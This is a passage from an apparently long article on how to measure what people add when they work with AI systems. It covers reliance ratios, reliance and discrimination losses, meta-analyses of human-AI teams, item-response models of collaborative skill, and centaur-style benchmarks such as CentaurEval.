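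Even both ratios together don't determine the contribution. Suppose an update lets the program correctly read 60 of the 100 scans that only the physician used to read correctly, which raises its accuracy to 91%. If she uses its advice as well as before, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.70, her contribution is 0.70 × 4 − 0.20 × 15, or −0.2 points. She has fewer program mistakes to catch but as many chances as before to reject a correction. A report of the two ratios should therefore include the number of cases behind each.

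### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A physician may reasonably accept advice that is right in 95% of similar cases, but the usual definition counts this as over-reliance whenever the advice is wrong. The definition can also lead to contradictory recommendations. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, it seems that people should have followed the AI more. But several researchers who examined such teams found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed the AI less.

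Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, which is the switch fraction under another name. They then compare the team's score *T* with three others:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever member is better on average.
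- *R*, the benchmark, is the expected score of a rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks one.
- *R*ₘ is the best score that this rational decision maker could reach if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the real score then has two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

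discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *T*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the two losses add up to less than 1, the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone.

In the first hospital, the baseline is the program's 85%. If the rational decision maker can always tell whether the physician or the program is right, the benchmark is oracle selection, at 95%. The table compares how the physician handles the program's advice with three other ways of handling it.

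| Person | Reliance level | *R*ₘ | *T* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 60% | 95% | 89% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Switches at random in 60% of disagreements | 60% | 95% | 83% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always follows the program | 100% | 85% | 85% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always keeps her first answer | 0% | 80% | 80% | 1.5 | 0 |

The physician follows the program in 150 of their 250 disagreements, which is also the number in which the program is right. Her entire loss comes from accepting its answer on 30 scans where she was right and rejecting it on 30 where it was right. She therefore needs help recognising which scans the program gets wrong, rather than advice to trust it more or less.

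The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Guo and colleagues mostly used one that assumes the decision maker can know which answer is better in each case, so the measured losses include some that no one could avoid. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious version, which groups similar cases and uses whichever of the human or the AI does better in each group. The physician's first answers and the program's answers never justify overruling the program. If the rational decision maker saw only those answers, the benchmark would therefore equal the baseline and neither loss would be defined. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit estimates that people can average.

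Comparing the AI's score with that of a perfectly rational participant can show that an experiment was unlikely to produce a human contribution. Guo and colleagues did this when they reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. A perfectly rational participant would have scored barely higher than the AI alone, so people could have added almost nothing. They also found that telling participants how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss.

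Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or themselves. He and colleagues found evidence of the second cause in an experiment where participants who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly relied less on the AI than participants who assessed themselves accurately. A short tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But it didn't significantly improve reliance overall, and participants who had underestimated themselves used the advice less well afterwards. They may have learned that they were better than they thought and concluded too quickly that they were better than the AI.

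### What a first answer changes

An experiment that doesn't collect first answers can still measure *T* − *A*, but not the switch fraction or the two relative ratios, because there is no way to tell which answers the advice changed.

Asking people for a first answer creates a different problem, because it changes how they use the advice. According to He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of three ways to make people think harder, and it reduced over-reliance. People who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it, or may have looked at the case more carefully.

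Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI without helping them choose the cases in which to rely on it.

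The ratios from a two-stage experiment may therefore not hold for a radiologist whose screen shows the program's marks from the start. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning some participants to see the advice immediately and comparing the groups' final answers. Only two of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used both arrangements.

### An experiment with evenly matched partners

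In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted that studies reporting that AI explanations helped people had usually used tasks at which the AI was much better than people. In one earlier study of deceptive reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0% and the team 74.6%. The explanations helped people, but the team still scored more than 12 points below the AI alone.

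Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI would be about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. After each answer, all participants learned whether it was right. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always copying the AI.

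On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People with this advice also outscored both people alone and the AI alone on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores further. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

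Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance was a minor problem in the LSAT data, although this result looks like over-reliance. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss was discrimination loss. These estimates of the two losses are rougher than they would be in a two-stage experiment, because the people who received advice didn't first answer without it. In another reanalysis, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* finds that the teams gained nothing where the AI was wrong.

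The experiment shows that a human-AI team can outperform both the person and the AI alone, and it is a good example of how to test for this. But the 5-point gain depends partly on the design. Bansal and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI would score 84%, and a different selection would have left people more or fewer mistakes to correct. The AI was also a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Current models are far more capable, so the gain is weak evidence of how much people would add to one of them on the same reviews.

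### The average over many experiments

Researchers convert results to a standard scale to compare experiments with different scoring systems. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. The AI raised the scores of people judging beer reviews by 7 points, which corresponds to a *g* of about 1 because individual scores varied by roughly 7 points.

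In the 2024 review that supplied the hotel and bird examples, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and found 74 with usable measurements of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. These papers contained 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dating from January 2020 to June 2023.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
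| Team and better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team and better member, where the human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team and better member, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the AI helped people, but the teams were not complementary. The −0.23 compares each team with its better member, whereas the marginal human contribution compares the team with the AI alone. Where the AI was the better member, people made its results worse (−0.54). Where the human was better, the team beat the human by 0.46, so it beat the AI by even more. The average marginal human contribution must therefore be higher than −0.23, and could be positive.

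In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but stubbornness could produce the same pattern. Suppose that people keep 85% of their right answers against wrong advice and accept only 37% of the corrections they need, as in the bleeding study that Campagner and colleagues analysed. If, out of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 150 and only the human is right in 100, the team ends up about 1 percentage point below the AI. If those two numbers are reversed, the team ends up about 1.5 points above the human, even though people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their reluctance to take it haven't changed.

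The effect of teaming people with AI also depended on the type of task. It was negative when people had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and positive when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19). The estimate for creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

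These averages combine very different results, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, so the findings apply to AI-in-the-loop systems and provide little evidence about systems in which a program decides and a person corrects it. The losses also varied by publication year. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

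### Experiments with generative AI

Nearly all of these experiments predate the language models that people now use. *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 survey of experiments with generative AI, shares almost no studies with their earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20, still clearly negative, without the eight that fitted the statistical model worst. The apparent improvement of 2022 and 2023 has therefore not led to a general gain from teamwork, though the intervals are too wide to show that teams have become worse.

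AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage. The restriction to peer-reviewed experiments is a more important limitation. Peer review takes time, so many participants probably worked with models less capable than today's.

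Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results than those in which both answered the same question, whether the pair was compared with the human alone or with the better of the human and the AI. This fits the idea that people contribute more when they do what they are good at, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the association doesn't prove it.

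*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over the human alone when the AI explained its advice, which seems to conflict with the results of Bansal and colleagues. Two experiments suggest how both could be right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations apparently made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.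 If the AI is usually right, following it more improves on the human alone, but it doesn't increase what the human adds to the AI, which depends on overruling the AI when it is wrong.

### Open-ended work, long collaboration and real stakes

All of these reliance measures need a clear moment at which the advice arrives, and those that distinguish good reliance from bad also need a known right answer. Work with a language model often lacks both. Suppose a manager asks one which of two suppliers to choose. It recommends the cheaper supplier and warns that the other has had delays. She chooses the other supplier but, because of the warning, first negotiates a penalty for late delivery. The switch fraction would count the advice as rejected, although it changed the contract. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a model's output can be partly right, and that its influence can build up over many turns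 of a conversation.

They suggest measuring how much the final text differs from a person's draft and how the meaning of its sentences and paragraphs changes. This would show how much of the AI's material people adopt, but not whether that material is good. They would also judge reliance by its outcome, so anyone who relied on a model and didn't reach their goal would count as having over-relied on it. This repeats the mistake that Guo and colleagues object to, because someone who follows sound advice and is unlucky hasn't relied on it too much.

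Most experiments are also short. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and 16 on the LSAT questions. People who use the same program for months might learn where it fails, or might stop checking it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn, for example by never telling them whether they had been right. Teams did somewhat better where participants received such feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The averages may therefore underestimate how well experienced users perform when they learn of their mistakes, and may be more accurate for physicians who seldom do.

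The people and the stakes also differ from those of professional work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Participants who answered questions about beer reviews earned five cents for each right answer, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Wrong advice was also far more common than it is in many workplaces. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the advice was wrong on two questions out of six, which gave participants good reason to check every answer. At the Israeli dairy, only about one alert in 4,000 was false. Checking every alert there would have been almost entirely wasted effort, and an operator who had stopped checking would have been unlikely to catch the false one.

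## Separating the ability to work alone from the ability to work with AI

A human-AI team may do well because the person knows the subject, the questions are easy, or the person is good at using the AI. An average score does not separate these causes. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann try to separate them in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (latest version November 2026) by estimating two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI.

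### Abilities and difficulties

Their method is item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. Someone who gets two hard questions right out of three may be abler than someone who gets three easy ones right. The theory therefore gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

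If the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if the ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher and 27% if one unit lower. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, had already used such a model to study how people perceive AI teammates.

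Write logistic(*x*) for 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). Riedl and Weidmann's main equation gives the probability that person *i* answers question *j* correctly:

alone: logistic(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: logistic(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

Here θᵢ is a person's solo ability and κᵢ is their ability with AI. The question's difficulty is βⱼ for people working alone, and γⱼ is how much that difficulty changes when they have the AI. Suppose a person has a solo ability of 0.2 and an ability with AI of 1.5, and a question has a difficulty of 1 alone and 0.7 with AI. The person then has a 31% chance of answering it correctly alone and a 69% chance with AI.

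Riedl and Weidmann call κᵢ − θᵢ the person's "boost". It compares the team with the person alone, so it measures augmentation and counts every answer the person copied from the AI. If everyone copied every answer, they would all have the same ability with AI, so the people who were worst alone would get the largest boost without contributing anything.

### What the answers showed

The data come from the *ChatBench* experiment (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The 667 people in the analysis each answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine others with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A randomly chosen group also had to try each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat. In total, participants gave 11,008 answers to 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. About five people answered each question alone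 and about 15 answered it with AI. This overlap makes it possible to estimate how difficult the questions are.

People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. The 2025 version of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reported gains of 29 and 23 points for the same number of participants, so the estimates seem to depend a good deal on how the researchers analyse the data.

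Everyone worked alone first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Riedl and Weidmann checked this using the people who answered a second round of questions alone before using the AI. These people did slightly worse in the second round, which suggests that tiredness made the gains from AI look a little too small.

The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the ranking changed a lot. The variance in ability between people was 59% smaller with AI, and people with low solo ability gained most. This is partly a ceiling effect, because someone who already gets nearly every multiple-choice question right alone has little room to improve.

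The figure of 0.34 is less certain than its interval suggests. With only three solo questions per person, the typical uncertainty about someone's solo ability was as large as the spread of ability across people. To allow for this, the model pulls each estimate towards the average, so that three right answers out of three don't imply unlimited ability. This works for describing a population but not for ranking individuals, and Riedl and Weidmann don't try to rank them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data from AI models often look unlike data from human tests. The answers in Riedl and Weidmann's study do come from people, though there are very few from each person.

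When Riedl and Weidmann looked only at participants with six solo questions, the correlation between solo ability and ability with AI rose from 0.34 to 0.64. In the same group, ability on one set of solo questions had a correlation of only 0.82 with ability on another set. Working with AI therefore seems to draw on something besides solo ability, and a statistical comparison still favoured two abilities over one. But the two may be much less distinct than the correlation of 0.34 suggests.

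### What people added to each AI

Chang and colleagues tested each AI alone in more than one way. In a letter-only test, the AI had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In a free-text test, it received the question with its options and could write out its reasoning, as it could in the chats with participants. The table shows their results averaged over all 396 questions. The ranges for Llama cover people who went directly to the AI and people who answered alone first.

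| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 78% | 69–73% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Marginal human contribution, letter only | +7 points | +30 to +34 points |
| Marginal human contribution, free text | −9 points | +5 to +9 points |

Whether people raised or lowered GPT-4o's score depends on which test of the AI alone is used for comparison. The free-text test is fairer, because the letter-only test doesn't let the AI work through a mathematical problem as it would in a conversation. Compared with the free-text results, people lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points and raised Llama's by 5 to 9. Chang and colleagues' standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points on each difference, so the loss with GPT-4o is clear, and the gain with Llama is probably real but may be small.

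Most of the gain over Llama came from the moral questions. Llama alone scored 49% on them and teams scored 72–74%, but the people who worked with Llama had scored 79% on such questions by themselves. They mainly kept Llama's poor moral judgments out of the teams' answers.

The loss with GPT-4o is partly due to the interface, which didn't let people copy and paste the question. Anyone who pasted it in and accepted the reply would have scored about 87%.

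Using the letter-only scores, Riedl and Weidmann report that the gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrinks from 32 points when the models work alone to about six when they work with a person. They conclude that a model that fails most questions alone can be nearly as good a collaborator as a stronger one. But when the models answer in free text, Llama alone gets most of the questions right, and the gap is 23 points. Working with people narrows that gap to between six and nine points, partly because people made GPT-4o's results worse.

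Their model can still help to measure an individual's contribution. An extended version divides ability with AI into a part for the person and a part for the AI model, so that people who used different models can be compared. It also isolates the part of a person's collaborative skill that solo ability doesn't predict. One standard deviation of this skill corresponds to 0.65 units. On a question that an average team has a 78% chance of getting right, someone one standard deviation better at collaborating would have an 87% chance, and someone one standard deviation worse would have a 65% chance. If the AI alone had an 80% chance, the better collaborator would add 7 points and the worse one would subtract 15. Ability scores alone don't show whether a person improves on the AI, because their zero point isn't tied to the AI's own performance.

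### Questions that the AI could not solve

People who only copy the AI's answers shouldn't improve on questions the AI gets wrong, so Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions each AI could solve alone from those it couldn't. People improved on both kinds, by 1.40 log-odds units where the AI could solve the question and 0.80 where it couldn't. For someone with a 30% chance of answering correctly alone, these gains would raise the chance to 63% and 49%. People who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

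Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the AI was right in no more than half of its attempts when it answered with only a letter. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% in that test and 85% when it answered in free text. The AI must therefore have been able to answer many of the "unsolvable" questions in an ordinary chat, so a participant could have done better on them by copying its answers.

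A stricter test in the same paper uses the free-text scores and covers cases where the person and the AI would each probably be wrong alone. Suppose the person has a 30% chance of being right and the AI has a 40% chance. A team that always follows the AI would be right 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of cases, which is the oracle-selection score. A team that beats 58% must sometimes find correct answers that neither member would have given alone.

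In such cases, teams scored 4.6 percentage points higher than they would have by following the member more likely to be right on each question (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). People one standard deviation above average in collaborative skill beat this oracle-selection score by an estimated 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5). This is the paper's best evidence of synergy in the strict sense, though it applies to good collaborators on hard questions and depends on estimated probabilities. It is compatible with the overall loss with GPT-4o, because people can find a few new answers while losing many that the AI would have got right.

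Collaborative skill helped more on questions the AI tended to answer correctly. Riedl and Weidmann infer that the skill is not mainly the ability to correct the AI's mistakes. Much of it may be the ability to get the AI to do what it can already do, by describing the problem fully and accepting a good answer. That helps someone who would otherwise work alone, but it adds nothing to the results of an AI that would have received the full question anyway. A hospital that employs a physician to catch an AI's mistakes needs a different skill.

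Simulations from Riedl and Weidmann's model suggest that in 8.6% of cases, people answered correctly alone but incorrectly with GPT-4o. In about two thirds of these cases, GPT-4o could solve the question alone, and Riedl and Weidmann describe this as harm "despite correct advice". However, they inferred the advice from GPT-4o's solo score, and GPT-4o may have given a wrong answer in the actual conversation because the person left something out.

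### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into parts. Suppose the right treatment depends on four independent yes-or-no facts about a patient, each equally likely to be true or false.

| Fact | Who can tell | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he has diabetes | The physician and the program | Redundant |
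| Whether he is in acute pain | Only the physician | Unique to her |
| Whether he takes a certain drug | Only the program | Unique to it |
| Whether his blood pressure has changed between normal and high since last year | Neither alone, but both together | Synergistic |

For the last fact, the physician has today's reading and the program has last year's.

Each fact carries one bit of information. The physician alone therefore has 2 bits about the treatment, the program alone has 2 and together they have 4. In general, if *H* is the human's information, *A* the AI's and *Y* the outcome,

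I(*H*; *Y*) = redundant + unique to the human,

I(*A*; *Y*) = redundant + unique to the AI,

I(*H*, *A*; *Y*) = redundant + unique to the human + unique to the AI + synergistic.

Researchers can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. The totals of 2, 2 and 4 bits would also fit a case where each member had two unique bits and nothing was redundant or synergistic. Researchers therefore need an extra rule to determine the four values. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two members' totals. Here it would give 2 redundant bits, 2 synergistic bits and no unique information, which is wrong. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that in general this rule gives only an upper limit on redundancy, and that none of the alternatives is best for every purpose. They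 still want researchers to use information decomposition, because "synergy" in AI research now refers to several different things that nobody can compare.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to 3,038 answers from the 343 people who had answered alone before opening the chat. The two sources were whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI could solve the question alone, and the outcome was whether the final answer was right. They found that the synergistic part was positive overall and on the medium and hard questions. They estimated the information unique to the AI at zero, which they attribute to their rough measure of the AI's knowledge.

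This method adds less than it seems to, because the outcome it uses is the team's success rather than the correct answer. It therefore shows what predicted success, which may differ from what each member knew. The synergistic part can also be positive when the person makes the result worse than the program's alone. In the scan example, someone who switched to the program's answer in a random 60% of disagreements would score 83%, below the program's 85%. Her final answers would still contain synergistic information in this sense, because the two members' answers together would predict her successes better than either answer alone.

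Riedl and Weidmann recognise that random switching could produce their result, and they tested for it. Among 1,395 cases in which only the person or only the AI was right, they added how often people kept a right first answer to how often people ended up right when only the AI had been. These rates are close to the two relative reliance ratios. Someone who switches at random scores 1, and the physician in the first hospital scores 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50. The participants scored 1.47, so they evidently had some idea of when to trust the AI. This sum is better evidence of good judgment than the decomposition, although it too relies on the letter-only test to decide when the AI was right.

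### Who works well with AI

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that good collaborators are better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. They had GPT-4.1 rate each participant's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as explaining one's own level of knowledge or asking whether the AI could be wrong.

Higher ratings for perspective-taking went with better performance, and the association was stronger with AI than without it. The difference was 0.65 units per rating point, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26. For people working alone, the estimate was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, which is too uncertain to establish an association or rule one out. The difference was larger, at 1.53, when the rating left out signs of friendliness.

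The ratings are hard to interpret because they come from the same prompts that produced the AI's replies. GPT-4.1's instructions treated writing "answer this question" without saying what the question was as a sign of poor theory of mind. Such a prompt will get a bad reply however well the person understands other minds. Riedl and Weidmann partly avoid this problem by using a person's ratings on other questions to predict the quality of a reply, and the association remains. But someone who writes clear prompts on one question probably does so on the next. GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of the replies, so it may have favoured the same style in both sets of ratings.

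Human raters disagreed widely about individual conversations, with a single-rater reliability of 0.13 (1 is perfect), though averages over several raters were much more reliable. GPT-4.1 agreed moderately with those averages, at 0.42. Replies were also better when people's prompts stayed closer to the original wording of the question. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they haven't shown that perspective-taking causes better collaboration. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen group in perspective-taking could test this.

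### The beer, book and law-school questions again

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people received fixed advice and couldn't converse with the AI. The data cover 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. The last three rows of the table follow from the averages they report.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
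| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Oracle selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the available gain that teams achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| Human alone, where the AI was wrong | 81% | 86% | 59% |
| Team, where the AI was wrong | 70% | 73% | 44% |
| Team, where the AI was right | 95% | 92% | 83% |

Teams did worse than people working alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong across the three tasks, so their gains over people working alone came only from questions that the AI got right. Their gains over the AI alone came only from questions that it got wrong, since nobody can improve on a right answer. On the beer reviews, people corrected 73% of the AI's mistakes, which added 11.7 points to its score, and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 6.8. Their marginal contribution was therefore 4.9 points. Of the reviews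 that the AI got wrong, people working alone would have got 86% right, so the wrong advice reduced this contribution.

People also differed in how much they deferred to the AI. Two people can have the same overall accuracy even if one does very well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong, and the other does equally well in both cases. Riedl and Weidmann estimated deference separately from general accuracy. People varied almost as much in deference as in accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, and about half as much on the book reviews. A person who defers a lot will look like a good collaborator on a test where the AI is usually right and a poor one on a test where it is often wrong.

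The reanalysis is a negative control, a case in which a sound method should not find conversational synergy, but it is a weak one. No participant worked both alone and with AI, so Riedl and Weidmann couldn't use their main equation and had to fit a different model. They also knew exactly which of the AI's answers were wrong, whereas in the chatbot data they had to infer this from the letter-only test. That may explain some of the apparent difference between conversation and fixed advice.

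The reanalysis is more useful for checking whether the original gains would hold for other questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the team's advantage over its better member was 3.6 points for book reviews and 4.8 for beer reviews, and both intervals excluded zero. For the LSAT it was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The LSAT set had only 20 questions, and a different 20 might have shown no advantage.

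## Benchmarks that test a person and an AI together

Most experiments on human-AI teams test one or two AI models once. To learn how the human contribution changes as AI improves, researchers would have to repeat the same test with each new model. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, already allow this for AI models working alone. In *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that more benchmarks should include people. They call a test in which a person and an AI solve tasks together a "centaur evaluation", after the chess term for a player who teams up with a computer.

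### The case for centaur evaluations

Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that testing people and AI together would steer them towards helping people. Joint tests can also measure qualities that matter only to a user, such as whether the AI's explanations are useful, and they can be harder and more realistic. *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, adds that models soon reach the top of exam-style benchmarks, which then no longer separate good models from better ones.

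A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The web page borrows a formula from economics for the score *Y*:

*Y* = f(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the AI's computing budget, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. The human alone scores f(0, *L*), the AI alone f(*K*, 0) and the team f(*K*, *L*). The marginal human contribution is then

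*T* − *A* = f(*K*, *L*) − f(*K*, 0).

This comparison is fair only if the AI has the same budget with and without the person. Evaluators can also use the formula to ask what one more minute of human time would add. For example, ten minutes of a physician's attention might achieve most of what an hour does.

Ranking models by team score alone would not give developers the incentive that Haupt and Brynjolfsson want, because a model could top the ranking even if people added nothing to its performance. The web page avoids this problem by asking evaluators to report all three scores.

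### Cost, variation and repeatability

According to the web page, the main obstacles are that studies with people take time and money, that they are harder to reproduce than automated tests, and that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing them.

Variation between people can hide differences between models. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that good and poor collaborators are about 22 points apart on a typical question, more than twice the gap between teams using GPT-4o and teams using the much weaker Llama. Two laboratories could therefore rank the same models differently because they recruited different people. The problem is worse in a competition where each developer brings its own participants, since a developer with skilful users would seem to have a better model.

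Repeating a test is difficult because people remember tasks they have already done, and practice with one model may help them with the next. Simulated participants would avoid these problems, but according to the web page, there is not yet a simulation that researchers widely trust.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker AI model in place of the person. Other models either did seven work tasks themselves or wrote advice for the weaker model to use in doing them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the other models. These results support the claim that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how well it assists others. The benchmark can't show what people contribute, because no people took part.

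### CentaurEval

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested people on programming tasks. Their benchmark has 45 templates, each of which yields many versions of a task with different numbers, names and business settings. Each template combines a basic programming problem with complications that programmers meet at work, such as vague requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code and business rules. Luo and colleagues also added tedious coding to give people a reason to use the AI.

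The benchmark includes a template only if leading models nearly always failed it. The limit was one solved version out of 20 for Claude Sonnet 4, and one out of ten each for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 42 of the 45 templates, none of the three models solved any version.

One task is to write a program that removes matching pairs from a grid, after which the remaining pieces fall into the gaps. The instructions don't explain what happens when a column is empty, and instead refer to an old program that is correct but far too slow. The AI copied the old program's method, and its code ran out of time. The participant told it to ignore the old program and simply remove any pair it found. This was still too slow until the AI proposed rechecking only the rows and columns that had just changed. It then wrote about 200 lines of code, and the participant found most of the remaining bugs.

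The 45 participants were students and recent graduates in computing, aged 19 to 26, who regularly used AI coding tools. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4, and had an hour for each task. Luo and colleagues balanced the order of the tasks and split them over two days. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks without human help. In a fourth condition, a researcher fixed only procedural problems for it, such as a missing software package. Participants could see some tests while they worked, but a solution succeeded only if it also passed a larger set of hidden tests, which included limits on running time and memory.

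| Condition | Tasks passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| AI alone, procedural problems fixed | 13 of 450 | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| Human alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Team | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

The marginal human contribution is 30.4 percentage points (31.11 − 0.67), with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 41. It is 28.2 points when the baseline is the AI with its procedural problems fixed. Complementarity is the gain over the better member alone, which here was the human, and it is 12.2 points.

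The result is also evidence of synergy in the strict sense. Even if the AI alone and the people alone had solved entirely different tasks, oracle selection would have scored only 18.89% + 0.67%, or about 19.6%. The teams must therefore have solved some tasks that neither member would have solved alone, as in the grid example. Part of this gain depends on the time limit, because people working alone often couldn't interpret the requirements and write all the code within an hour. With more time, they might have needed the AI less.

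The contributions of the two members changed in opposite directions as tasks got harder:

| Difficulty | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus AI alone | Team minus human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% | 42.0 points | 6.7 points |
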